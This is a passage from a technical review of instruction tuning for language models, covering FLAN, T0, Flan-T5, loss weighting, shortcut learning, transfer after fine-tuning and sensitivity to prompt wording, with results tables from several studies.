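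Here *n*ᵢ is the number of examples in dataset *i*, and the sum runs over all datasets. The cap reduces the ratio of MNLI to CB examples to 12:1.

The model then learns to predict the answers. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the standard loss as:

loss = −Σ log P(answer token | instruction, earlier answer tokens) ÷ number of answer tokens

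If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is (0.69 + 0.22) ÷ 2, or about 0.46. The instruction is part of the model's input, but its tokens are not counted in the loss.

Multitask instruction tuning computes probabilities over the whole vocabulary, rather than only the label words as in prompt-based fine-tuning, so the model also has to learn what kind of answer to give. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a 50-token summary counts 50 times as much as a one-token answer to an NLI question.

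Finally, researchers test the model on types of task that they left out of training. Leaving out only the test dataset would be a weaker check, because a model trained on SNLI has already been trained on the task in MNLI.

### FLAN

Wei and colleagues applied this procedure to LaMDA-PT, a left-to-right model with 137 billion weights, and called the result FLAN. They grouped 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type and wrote ten templates for each dataset, up to three of which reversed the task. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate version of FLAN without that cluster's datasets. For the NLI test, they also left out paraphrase datasets because the two tasks are similar.

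These are zero-shot accuracies on four of the NLI datasets, with FLAN's averaged over its templates. ANLI is a set of difficult examples collected in three rounds.

| Dataset | Guessing | LaMDA-PT | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI, round 2 | 33.3% | 39.9% | 35.4% | 43.9% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.3% | 39.3% | 34.5% | 47.0% |
| CB | 33.3% | 42.9% | 46.4% | 64.1% |
| RTE | 50.0% | 73.3% | 63.5% | 78.3% |

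LaMDA-PT used prompts written for GPT-3, which may have lowered its scores. FLAN scored only 51.1% on the familiar genres of MNLI and 43.0% on SNLI, while models trained on those datasets score over 91%.

Across all task types, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. For that count, Wei and colleagues used labelled development examples to choose the best template for each dataset, so Perez and colleagues' objection to hidden tuning applies here too. Instruction tuning helped less on tasks that already consisted of finishing a sentence. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tasks that involved common sense or working out what a pronoun refers to.

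Training on many tasks might help even without instructions. To check, Wei and colleagues trained versions that saw only the name of the task and dataset, or no description at all:

| Training input | Test input | NLI | Average of four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 55.2 |
| Dataset name | Dataset name | 60.2 | 47.0 |
| Dataset name | Instructions | 52.8 | 46.6 |
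| No description | Instructions | 50.5 | 37.3 |

The model trained without descriptions did much worse overall, though part of the gap may be because it had never seen an instruction before the test. Using dataset names gave the best NLI score, but mainly because of a score of 83.9% on CB, which has only 56 test examples.

### T0 and the effect of model size

Wei and colleagues also tried smaller models. Instruction tuning improved performance on unseen tasks in models with 68 and 137 billion weights but reduced it in models with 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. They suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks took up all of the small models' capacity, leaving none for learning to follow instructions in general.

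Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, soon found that much smaller models could benefit. They trained T0 from the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, and the 3-billion-parameter version also improved. They used one model for all their tests and left four types of task out of its training: NLI, pronoun resolution, sentence completion and telling apart the senses of a word.

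T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, including every NLI dataset, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger. The comparison uses T0's median score over several prompts and GPT-3's published score on a single prompt. Unlike Wei and colleagues, Sanh and colleagues didn't use labelled examples to choose among prompts.

"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization" suggests two reasons why its small models improved and FLAN's didn't. The first is that T5 had learned to fill in hidden text before it learned to continue text, and other researchers had found this kind of pretraining more effective. The second is that the prompts were more varied. Thirty-six people contributed to the collection, and one prompt for QQP is written from the point of view of a Quora administrator who wants to merge duplicate questions.

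The evidence on prompt variety is mixed. When Sanh and colleagues went from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7, the median score rose on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets. Wei and colleagues found that using ten templates instead of one made little difference, while using more datasets per cluster helped a lot. Instruction tuning can also work in models with fewer than 8 billion weights.

### More tasks and longer instructions

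FLAN's instructions averaged only eight words, while crowdworkers who label data usually get a fuller explanation. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2022) reused such explanations for 61 tasks. Models trained with them did 19% better on unseen tasks than models trained without them.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, expanded this to 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Each has a definition, averaging 57 words, and examples of good and bad answers. They trained T5 on 757 of the English tasks to produce Tk-Instruct, and tested it on 119 others of different types. Every model received the definition and two solved examples. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording of the correct answer appears in the model's answer, in the same order:

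| Model | Weights | Score on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the answer of a solved example | – | 28.5 |
| T5 without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, partly with reinforcement learning from human preferences. Tk-Instruct had an advantage because it was trained on the same format as the test. T0 was not, and it did barely better than copying an example's answer, so its ability to follow instructions depended heavily on their style.

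Each time Wang and colleagues doubled the number of training tasks, the score of a 3-billion-weight model rose by about the same amount. Adding more examples of the same tasks stopped helping at 64 per task. Training on more tasks could also make up for a smaller model. T5-large, which has under a billion weights, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, about the same as the 3-billion-weight model after 128 tasks (48.4).

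### Mixing formats

A model trained on one format can do badly on another, as T0 did. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained only on task definitions scored 45.0 when given a definition and 36.4 when given two examples instead. A model trained only on pairs of examples scored 49.3 with examples and 22.4 with a definition.

Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, combined the FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions data with other sources, for a total of 1,836 tasks. They mixed three formats: instructions alone, instructions with solved examples, and chain-of-thought prompts, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. They trained a 3-billion-weight T5 on this mixture and then removed one ingredient at a time. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and none of it was in the training data:

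| Training mixture | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, with examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 50.3 | 52.4 | 35.8 | 34.1 |
| Without solved examples | 47.3 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 28.6 |
| Without chain-of-thought | 47.5 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 24.6 |
| Without reversed tasks | 41.7 | 41.2 | 32.2 | 23.5 |
| Without balancing the sources | 45.4 | 45.8 | 32.3 | 30.5 |

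Training with solved examples raised the MMLU score even when the test prompt had none. Longpre and colleagues found that replacing as little as 5% of the instruction-only prompts with prompts containing examples could greatly improve zero-shot performance, although they had expected a trade-off between the two formats. Results were best when 10% to 90% of the training prompts contained examples. The researchers concluded that mixing formats helps in every setting, but their table shows that on reasoning tasks tested without examples, the model scored three points higher when its training had no solved examples.

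Reversed tasks made the biggest difference to zero-shot MMLU performance, even though removing them didn't affect zero-shot performance on tasks in the training data. As the number of training tasks increased, performance on those tasks peaked at about 200 tasks, while MMLU performance kept rising up to the full 1,836 in all but the smallest of five T5 models.

To compare the data collections, Longpre and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on each. On MMLU with no examples in the prompt, it scored 35.6 with Super-NaturalInstructions, 41.4 with the original FLAN data, 46.1 with an expanded version of T0's data, and 50.3 with the full mixture. The T5 models trained on the full mixture, called Flan-T5, are a common starting point for fine-tuning on a single task.

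### Weighting the instruction and the answer

The standard loss ignores how well the model predicts the instruction. Chatterjee and colleagues tested whether it should, by giving the prompt and the answer separate weights:

loss = −(λₚ × Σ log P(prompt token) + λᵣ × Σ log P(answer token)) ÷ number of tokens with non-zero weight

Each probability depends on all the earlier tokens. The standard loss has λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1. Setting both to 1 treats instruction tuning as continued pretraining.

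They trained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three instruction datasets, trying 35 pairs of loss weights for each of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. They then averaged each model's scores on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, following instructions and conversation. The best pair of weights beat the standard loss in all 15 combinations, with a mean relative gain of 6.55% but a median of only 2.15%. The largest gain was for Mistral-7B on one dataset, where the score rose from 53.2 to 64.0.

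The best results usually came from a low to moderate weight on the prompt and a moderate to high weight on the answer. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that full weight on the answers encourages a model to memorise common response patterns. They also found that standard instruction tuning made models assign lower probabilities to prompts, which might make the models worse at understanding instructions.

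The 6.55% figure is probably too high, because it comes from the best of 35 settings, chosen on the same benchmarks used to report it. Even if all 35 were equally good, one would score highest by luck. If the results were also independent, the standard loss would come first in none of the 15 comparisons about 65% of the time, since (34/35)¹⁵ ≈ 0.65.

One result suggests how noisy the scores are. For Mistral-7B on the largest dataset, the best setting gave the prompt no weight and only reduced the weight on the answer. This multiplies the loss by a constant, which should hardly affect training with an optimiser like Adam, yet the score rose from 63.7 to 64.7.

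Chatterjee and colleagues also trained all the models further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The average gain was 8.01% when they chose the weights again after this stage, and 2.44% when they kept the weights that had been best before it. The smaller gain is probably closer to what someone could expect in practice. No single pair of weights was best across models and datasets, so a user would still need some way to choose.

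### Does mixing tasks discourage shortcuts?

Word overlap helps a model on MNLI but not in translating a sentence or sorting news articles. No dataset's shortcut predicts the answer across the whole mixture, so multitask training might make a model less dependent on each shortcut. There are good reasons to doubt this hypothesis.

The instruction identifies the task, so the model can learn to use word overlap only when the question is about entailment. Translation examples then do nothing to discourage the shortcut. Related tasks can also share a shortcut. T0 was not trained on NLI data, but it was trained on QQP, where questions that share their words are usually duplicates. It could have learned the overlap heuristic from QQP and applied it to NLI.

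T0's training data also included PAWS, which is full of counterexamples to the heuristic. If T0 did well on HANS, it might be because of PAWS and not the variety of tasks. A fair test would have to vary the number of tasks and exclude such counterexamples.

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) tested multitask training without instructions. Training on additional datasets significantly improved HANS accuracy for BERT-base but not for RoBERTa-base. Removing one of the extra datasets hardly changed accuracy on ordinary test data, but the effect on challenge sets depended on which dataset was removed. About 85% of the 727 training examples found to resemble those in HANS involved lexical overlap, so the study suggests that further progress may require more examples of the other two kinds in HANS. These results suggest that having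 the right counterexamples matters more than variety in the training data.

FLAN's results are more encouraging. A version trained without paraphrase or NLI data scored 61.5% on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, where word overlap alone is little help, compared with 53.5% for LaMDA-PT with solved examples in the prompt. FLAN also scored 4 to 8 points higher than LaMDA-PT on the three rounds of ANLI, which *Mind the instructions* (2023) uses alongside HANS as a test without MNLI's usual shortcuts. But FLAN may have scored higher only because it was better at interpreting the questions, while still relying on shortcuts as much as before.

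Sanh and colleagues did vary the number of datasets, in a test of gender stereotypes called WinoBias. The task is to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In half of the test, the correct answer fits a stereotype, and in the other half it goes against one, so a model that relies on stereotypes does better on the first half. These are average accuracies on the harder of the two types of sentence, with gaps calculated before rounding:

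| Datasets | Prompts per dataset | Fits stereotype | Against stereotype | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 1 | 73.7% | 60.5% | 13.2 |
| 39 | 5.7 | 78.1% | 67.7% | 10.4 |
| 39 (T0) | 8.0 | 68.0% | 61.9% | 6.0 |
| 49 | all available | 66.6% | 57.2% | 9.4 |
| 55 | all available | 63.8% | 55.9% | 7.9 |

Adding datasets to T0 didn't narrow the gap, contrary to the hypothesis. Adding prompts did, but the increase from 5.7 to 8.0 lowered accuracy on both halves, and the gap shrank only because accuracy fell further on the stereotypical half. Gender stereotypes are also common in pretraining text, so they are a different kind of shortcut from one a model learns from a single labelled dataset.

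## Does instruction tuning improve transfer beyond plain fine-tuning?

Instruction tuning usually makes a model a better starting point for fine-tuning on a single task. There is much less evidence on whether the resulting model is more robust than one produced by plain fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model on the task's labelled data without instruction tuning first. Most studies test the fine-tuned models only on in-distribution data.

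The claim that instruction tuning improves transfer can refer to any of three comparisons:

- Zero-shot accuracy: an instruction-tuned model against an untuned one, on a task that neither has trained on.
- In-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning: both models train on the same task, then take that task's ordinary test.
- Out-of-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning: the same two fine-tuned models take a test drawn from a different source.

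FLAN's lead over LaMDA-PT on unseen tasks was a zero-shot result. More recently, *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 94 tasks. In every model family, the tuned version did at least as well overall, although it did worse on some individual tasks in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families. Some of the tuned models had also gone through reinforcement learning from human preferences, so any gains may not come from instruction tuning alone.

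An instruction-tuned model's zero-shot lead matters less to someone with thousands of labelled examples, who can fine-tune either model. Fine-tuning teaches the task to the model that wasn't instruction-tuned, and that might be enough to eliminate the lead.

### Flan-T5 and T5 after fine-tuning on one task

Longpre and colleagues tested whether the lead survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 on one task at a time. Seven of the benchmarks were in Flan-T5's instruction-tuning data, including BoolQ, RTE and ANLI. Five were not:

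- WANLI, an NLI dataset that GPT-3 helped to write
- MedNLI, which is NLI on medical text
- CondaQA, which has questions about negation
- PubmedQA, which has questions about medical research
- CxC, where the task is to judge how similar two image captions are

Fine-tuned Flan-T5 did at least as well as fine-tuned T5 on both groups of tasks, and often better. On some tasks, usually those with little training data, Flan-T5 did better without fine-tuning than T5 did with it.

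Flan-T5 also reached its best accuracy much sooner than T5 on all five tasks outside the mixture. Each run lasted 100,000 steps with 128 sequences per step, which gave T5 plenty of time to catch up, but it still peaked at a lower accuracy. Longpre and colleagues argue that starting from instruction-tuned models would also save computing power, because one demanding round of instruction tuning can shorten many later rounds of fine-tuning.

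The five tasks outside the mixture measure in-distribution performance rather than robustness. MedNLI, for example, was new to Flan-T5 before fine-tuning, but the researchers then fine-tuned and tested both models on it. To measure robustness, they could have fine-tuned both models on MNLI and tested them on MedNLI.

### Training a soft prompt

Wei and colleagues compared FLAN with LaMDA-PT using soft prompts. A soft prompt is a short list of vectors placed before the input's word vectors. Training adjusts these vectors, which need not correspond to real words, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

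Wei and colleagues trained soft prompts of ten vectors for the SuperGLUE tasks. For each task, they used a version of FLAN whose instruction tuning had included no tasks of the same type. FLAN did better than LaMDA-PT both with the full training sets and with only 32 examples, in many cases by more than 10%, especially with the smaller sets. The training settings probably didn't favour FLAN, since the researchers had picked several of them because those settings improved LaMDA-PT's results in early experiments.

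However, training only ten vectors can't add much to a model's abilities. It mostly has to draw out existing ones, which should favour a model already trained on many tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights and could close more of the gap. The tests were also in-distribution, like those of Longpre and colleagues.

### Legal tasks at four model sizes

Niklaus, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *LawInstruct*, asked whether to start from T5 or Flan-T5 when adapting a model to law. They collected 58 legal datasets, wrote instructions for them, and trained both models on an equal mixture of this legal data and the general Flan data. They then tested the models on LegalBench, a set of 162 legal tasks, without further training. The table gives average scores:

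| Model size | Starting from T5 | Starting from Flan-T5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 29.5 | 31.5 | 2.0 |
| Base | 36.2 | 44.1 | 7.9 |
| XL (3 billion weights) | 40.3 | 59.1 | 18.8 |
| XXL (11 billion weights) | 51.4 | 60.0 | 8.6 |

Flan-T5 was the better starting point at every size, though the difference for the smallest model wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.058).

This experiment isn't a clean test of plain fine-tuning, because the models trained on many tasks at once and the T5 versions also received some instruction tuning. If they followed the standard recipe of 2,000 steps with 64 examples per step, they saw about 128,000 examples, half of them from the Flan collection, which has about 15 million. The table therefore compares a little instruction tuning with a lot of it, and doesn't show what happens without any.

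### Which fine-tuned model does better on shifted data?

A direct test would fine-tune the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model on the same dataset, then evaluate both on data from other sources. Such tests are hard to find, even among studies from 2025 and 2026.

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen, et al., 2023) introduces BOSS, a benchmark that would suit this purpose. It covers sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition, and extractive question answering. Each task has one dataset for training and in-distribution testing and three for out-of-distribution testing.

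They built it because many earlier tests of robustness were too easy. To choose the sentiment datasets, they trained T5-large on Amazon product reviews and measured its accuracy elsewhere:

| Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 90.9% |
| IMDb film reviews | 92.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 89.3% |
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 75.2% |
| SemEval (tweets) | 49.9% |
| DynaSent (sentences written to fool a model) | 47.4% |

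Accuracy didn't fall on IMDb, so a test on it would have made the model look perfectly robust. BOSS uses SST, SemEval and DynaSent instead. The labels may explain part of the difference, because IMDb has only positive and negative reviews, while those three datasets also have neutral examples.

Yuan and colleagues also varied model size, training time, the amount of data and the number of trainable weights, and plotted out-of-distribution scores against in-distribution ones. For sentiment, out-of-distribution scores rose linearly with in-distribution scores. For question answering, they rose slowly at first and then faster. For models trained on MNLI and tested on ANLI, they fell and then rose, staying between about 28% and 38%. Random guessing would score 33%.

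Because the curve is V-shaped, a three-point advantage for Flan-T5 over T5 on MNLI could mean a higher or lower expected score on ANLI, depending on which side of the V the models were on. Researchers would need to trace a curve for each starting point and compare the curves at equal MNLI accuracy.

BOSS doesn't settle whether instruction tuning helps, although it tests both T5 and the instruction-tuned T0, each with 3 billion parameters. It mainly compares smaller fine-tuned models with large language models. With enough training data, the fine-tuned models did much better on in-distribution examples, while the large models with in-context learning did better on out-of-distribution ones. The large models were LLaMA, which was not instruction-tuned, and two OpenAI models that were. They also differed from the fine-tuned models in size and pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate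 the effect of instruction tuning.

The closest thing to a direct test is the synonym attack that Yang and colleagues ran on T5 and Flan-T5, which uses adversarial edits instead of new domains. These are the fine-tuned models' accuracies on IMDb reviews, before and under attack:

| Weights | T5, original | Flan-T5, original | T5, attacked | Flan-T5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 84.8% | 84.5% | 12.6% | 8.8% |
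| 220 million | 80.1% | 87.8% | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| 770 million | 90.5% | 91.4% | 15.4% | 11.7% |
| 3 billion | 91.5% | 92.3% | 32.6% | 23.3% |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy on the original reviews at three of the four model sizes but lowered accuracy under attack at three of the four. It did not lower accuracy under attack at the 220-million-weight size, where T5 was unusually poor even on the original reviews. At the other sizes, T5 and Flan-T5 were within a point of each other before the attack, so differences in ordinary accuracy can't explain why Flan-T5 did worse under attack.

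Yang and colleagues also tested models with 11 billion parameters, but two of their tables conflict. One lists attack success rates of 47.5% for T5 and 66.0% for Flan-T5. The other lists the 66.0%, and all the first table's other Flan-T5 figures, under T5. One table must be mislabeled, so it is unclear which model was harder to attack at that size.

This result shows that instruction tuning can raise accuracy on ordinary inputs without improving robustness. But it covers only one dataset and one kind of attack, which is too little to conclude that instruction tuning makes fine-tuned models fragile.

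### New abilities or better access to old ones?

Instruction tuning is more likely to have a benefit that lasts through fine-tuning if it teaches a model new skills. If it mainly helps the model understand what the user wants, labelled examples could supply the same information. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report on a scientific AI model, uses this reasoning to discuss whether further training should start from a base or an instruction-tuned model. In its experiments, starting from an instruction-tuned model gave acceptable final performance, but this doesn't establish that it was better than starting from a base model.

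Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, compared instruction-tuned models with base models given solved examples in the prompt. They thought testing a base model without examples would understate its abilities, since it might not recognise the task. They trained 90 models, using the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The instruction-tuning data came from 37 of the FLAN tasks.

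They tested each model in five ways:

- the base model with no examples
- the base model with correct examples from the task's training data
- an instruction-tuned model with no examples
- a model trained to write its own examples and then answer
- the base model with the examples that this other model had written

The last arrangement separates understanding an instruction from solving the task. The tuned model writes examples of the task from the instruction, and the base model uses them to find the answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that the tuned model could write useful examples even for new tasks.

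Without examples, the base model scored close to chance. With correct examples, its scores across tasks correlated significantly with those of the instruction-tuned model. The scores were most alike on BIG-Bench, a collection of varied, often difficult problems that was not in the instruction-tuning data. The instruction-tuned model solved none of the BIG-Bench tasks that the base model failed when given examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning extends what a base model can do, depending on the training tasks, but doesn't create fundamentally new abilities.

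They also checked whether the two kinds of model failed in the same way. Both did worse when the prompt labeled the sentences in an NLI problem "Input 1" and "Input 2" instead of "Premise" and "Hypothesis", and both did poorly when the prompt was in Scottish Gaelic.

The correlation alone can't rule out that the instruction-tuned model learned something new. For example, if a base model scores 40%, 50% and 60% on three tasks and its instruction-tuned version scores 70%, 80% and 90%, their rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the tuned model scores 30 points higher on every task. The study also found no BIG-Bench task that only the tuned model could solve, which is better evidence that it didn't learn something new, but the study used just six of these tasks.

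The results also apply only to supervised instruction tuning of fairly small, older models. Bigoulaeva and colleagues argue more broadly that language models can extend patterns from pretraining but can't make truly novel inferences. Their experiments can't establish this for current models, which are far more capable and go through extensive reinforcement learning.

Instruction tuning may make some existing abilities harder to use. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) blended base models with their instruction-tuned versions in different proportions and tested the blends with examples in the prompt. The best blend scored a few percentage points higher than either original model. The method resembles the weight averaging that Wortsman and colleagues used on image models, although this study tested in-context learning, not robustness.

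In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, T5 didn't catch up with Flan-T5 when both were fine-tuned. If instruction tuning only improved access to old abilities, we would expect T5 to catch up after enough fine-tuning. One reason it didn't could be that Flan-T5 had learned useful skills from labelled data for other tasks, which it could have done without any instructions.

### Other explanations for the gains

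Instruction tuning adds a lot of labelled data. When Flan-T5 beats T5 on MedNLI, Flan-T5 has trained on millions of labelled examples before fine-tuning on MedNLI, while T5 has trained mostly on raw text. Research that predates instruction tuning found that training on an intermediate task can help with a later one. Any advantage over plain fine-tuning may therefore come from the additional supervision rather than the instructions.

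Some of that data may also closely resemble the test task. Flan-T5 had already trained on several NLI datasets, so MedNLI and WANLI tested it on a familiar task with new text. WANLI is especially close because its examples imitate difficult patterns in MNLI. The gains on question answering and caption similarity show that Flan-T5's advantage wasn't limited to NLI, but the Flan data also contain many question-answering tasks.

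Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested the effect of similar tasks by training four versions of Llama 2 13B and testing them on MNLI and QNLI (where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question). All but the last version also trained on every type of task other than NLI:

- one included the test task itself
- one included a different NLI task
- one had no NLI tasks
- one trained only on tasks that involve writing text, such as summarising

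Accuracy tended to fall as the training tasks became less like the test task. The trend wasn't statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to having only two test tasks, but it fits their broader results. The instruction-tuned model did best on tasks it had trained on, less well on related tasks, and worst on unrelated ones.

A model can also gain by learning how to phrase its answers. If the correct label is "Yes" and the model writes "The clause applies", an automatic scorer may mark it wrong. Niklaus and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that this matters. They trained Flan-T5 further on legal data, general Flan data or both, and compared the LegalBench scores:

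| Model size | No further training | Legal data | General data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20.8 | 11.1 | 32.8 | 31.5 |
| Base | 31.4 | 20.9 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| XL | 48.3 | 46.2 | 57.0 | 59.1 |
| XXL | 33.5 | 53.1 | 60.4 | 60.0 |

Training on general data raised the legal scores at every model size, and slightly outperformed the mixture of general and legal data for the smallest and largest models. Training on legal data alone lowered the scores at three of the four sizes. Niklaus and colleagues suggest that their legal instructions were worded too differently from the Flan ones. If the main problem had been a lack of legal knowledge, we would have expected the opposite pattern.

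Two other results suggest a problem with the form of the answers. Before further training, the smallest Flan-T5 scored 0.3% on tasks about spotting legal issues. It would have scored far higher by giving the same valid label every time, so it probably wasn't giving valid labels. Flan-T5 XXL averaged 31.3 on LegalBench when Niklaus and colleagues tested it, but 60.1 when LegalBench's creators did. Further training raised the lower score only to about the level of the higher one, which the same model had reached without that training.

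Learning the format should matter less once both models have been fine-tuned on thousands of examples, since T5 can learn from them which answers are allowed. It could matter a lot with 32 examples, and in out-of-distribution tests whose labels or layout differ from the fine-tuning data.

### How to isolate the effect of the instructions

A controlled experiment would start with three copies of one pretrained model. One would go straight to fine-tuning. The other two would first train on the same labelled examples from many tasks, in the same order and for the same number of steps. One of these two would get instructions with the examples, and the other would get an arbitrary code for each dataset, such as "Task 17", instead.

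All three would then fine-tune on the same single task in the same format. Suppose they reach equal in-distribution accuracy and score as follows on out-of-distribution data (the numbers are invented):

| Training before fine-tuning | Out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Many tasks, with codes | 66% |
| Many tasks, with instructions | 67% |

Six points of the improvement would come from the extra labelled data and one from the instructions. Someone who compared only the first and last models would attribute all seven points to instruction tuning.

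Wei and colleagues ran a similar control on FLAN, but their zero-shot tests disadvantaged models that had never seen an instruction. Fine-tuning all the models on the same format would largely remove this problem.

A fair comparison of T5 and Flan-T5 also needs test data that neither model has trained on. BOSS uses ANLI as one of its out-of-distribution tests for NLI, but the Flan data include all three rounds of ANLI, so after both models are fine-tuned on MNLI, the test is new only to T5. To avoid this overlap, researchers would have to remove every test dataset from the instruction-tuning data and retrain the model, which they can't do if the training data are private.

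They could also run the experiment with and without NLI and paraphrase tasks in the first stage of training, since counterexamples such as those in PAWS could raise accuracy on HANS by themselves. If accuracy on HANS still improved without those tasks, and improved more with instructions than with codes, that would be much better evidence that instructions themselves make a fine-tuned model more robust.

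## How much does the wording of a prompt or instruction matter?

Wording can change a model's accuracy by several points, but often for reasons that have little to do with what the words mean. In few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning, a template with the wrong question for the task can work about as well as one with the right question. Instruction-tuned models tend to do worse with phrasings that weren't in their training data. Some recent models have fairly stable average accuracy across rewordings, but their answers to individual questions still change.

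### Training with the wrong question

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, wrote more than 30 templates for NLI, of five types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | (premise) Are we justified in saying that "(hypothesis)"? |
| Moderately misleading | (premise) Can that be paraphrased as: "(hypothesis)"? |
| Extremely misleading | (premise) Is this a sports news? (hypothesis) |
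| Irrelevant | (premise) (a remark about boiling fish flakes) (hypothesis) |
| Empty | (premise) (hypothesis) |

They fine-tuned ALBERT with each template on 4 to 256 examples from RTE, using "yes" and "no" as the label words. If templates work as instructions, the model should learn faster with instructive templates than with an irrelevant one, such as a remark about fish.

ALBERT learned equally fast from the irrelevant and the instructive templates. It did about as well with the extremely misleading templates, but significantly worse with the moderately misleading ones. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did as well with the moderately misleading templates as with the instructive ones, and worse with the extremely misleading ones. This reversal is hard to explain if both models were using the templates as instructions.

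A prompt can therefore help even if the model does not understand it. The labelled examples already define the task, and training can adjust the weights to suit whatever text surrounds the examples. The prompt can still help by turning the task into word prediction, which the model learned in pretraining.

The layout of the template does matter. Empty templates did much worse than instructive ones on average, but one that put the blank between the premise and the hypothesis did nearly as well after 32 examples. The 11-point drop on SNLI that Gao and colleagues reported also came from moving the blank and leaving out punctuation, not from changing the question.

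### Label words matter more than the template

One reply is that models do respond to meaning, but mainly that of the label words. Webson and Pavlick tested 13 sets of label words. With 32 examples and the best instructive template, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with "yes" for entailment and "no" for non-entailment than with the two swapped. Arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog" also slowed learning. With many of these pairs, models struggled to reach 60% even after 64 examples, on a task where guessing gives about 50%. This fits Le Scao and Rush's finding that meaningless label words reduce performance most when data are scarce.

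Still, the models responded to label words quite differently from people. "Agree" and "disagree" mean almost the same as "yes" and "no" here, yet models learned much more slowly with them, and the gap closed only at 256 examples. Models often did better with a misleading template that used "yes" and "no" than with a correct one that used "cat" and "dog", although a person could learn the "cat" and "dog" labels from a few examples.

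The models don't seem to ignore the template entirely, because the misleading and empty templates generally did worse than the irrelevant ones.

A third possible explanation is that the models rely on shortcuts instead of learning to judge entailment, so the question hardly affects their answers. A model that mostly counts the words two sentences share, for example, could do so whatever text stands between them. Webson and Pavlick doubted this explanation because their models did reasonably well on HANS in preliminary zero-shot tests. But fine-tuned models may still rely on shortcuts, since Utama and colleagues found that few-shot training lowered HANS accuracy.

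### New phrasings for instruction-tuned models

An instruction-tuned model often has no labelled examples of the task, so it depends more on the instruction. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for standard test tasks. The study compared the 319 resulting instructions, which were not in the models' training data, with instructions that were.

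They tested Flan-T5, T0++ (a version of T0 trained on more datasets) and Alpaca, which is a LLaMA model trained on machine-written instructions. The tasks came from MMLU and BIG-Bench Lite, a small subset of BIG-Bench. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Phrasings from training | New phrasings | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 57.3% | 54.2% | 3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 61.4% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
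| T0++ 11B | 52.6% | 49.8% | 2.8 |
| Alpaca 7B | 44.1% | 38.5% | 5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | 49.1% | 43.9% | 5.2 |

The mean drop is 3.8 points. Elsewhere in the paper, Sun and colleagues report larger drops of over five points on average and 6.9 points for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5. They don't explain the difference.

The drops varied widely around these averages. On MMLU, most of the models lost less than a point, perhaps because the new phrasings there resembled the training ones. On BIG-Bench tasks with several categories, the smaller Alpaca fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. Results also became less predictable with new phrasings. On the BIG-Bench question-answering tasks, the standard deviation across phrasings for Flan-T5 11B rose from 1.8 to 8.5 points, so a user could easily pick a wording that performs poorly. Among Flan-T5 models ranging from 80 million to 11 billion weights, the larger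 ones didn't show a smaller drop.

Unfamiliar wording may not be the only cause, because the two sets of instructions also differed in how specific they were. The training instructions were written for a general type of task, while the students wrote many of theirs for one particular task.

### Aligning equivalent instructions

Sun and colleagues tried to make models respond the same way to equivalent instructions. They had GPT-4 paraphrase about 1,000 training instructions for each model. They then trained a soft prompt on these, penalizing the KL divergence between the model's output for a paraphrase and its output for the original.

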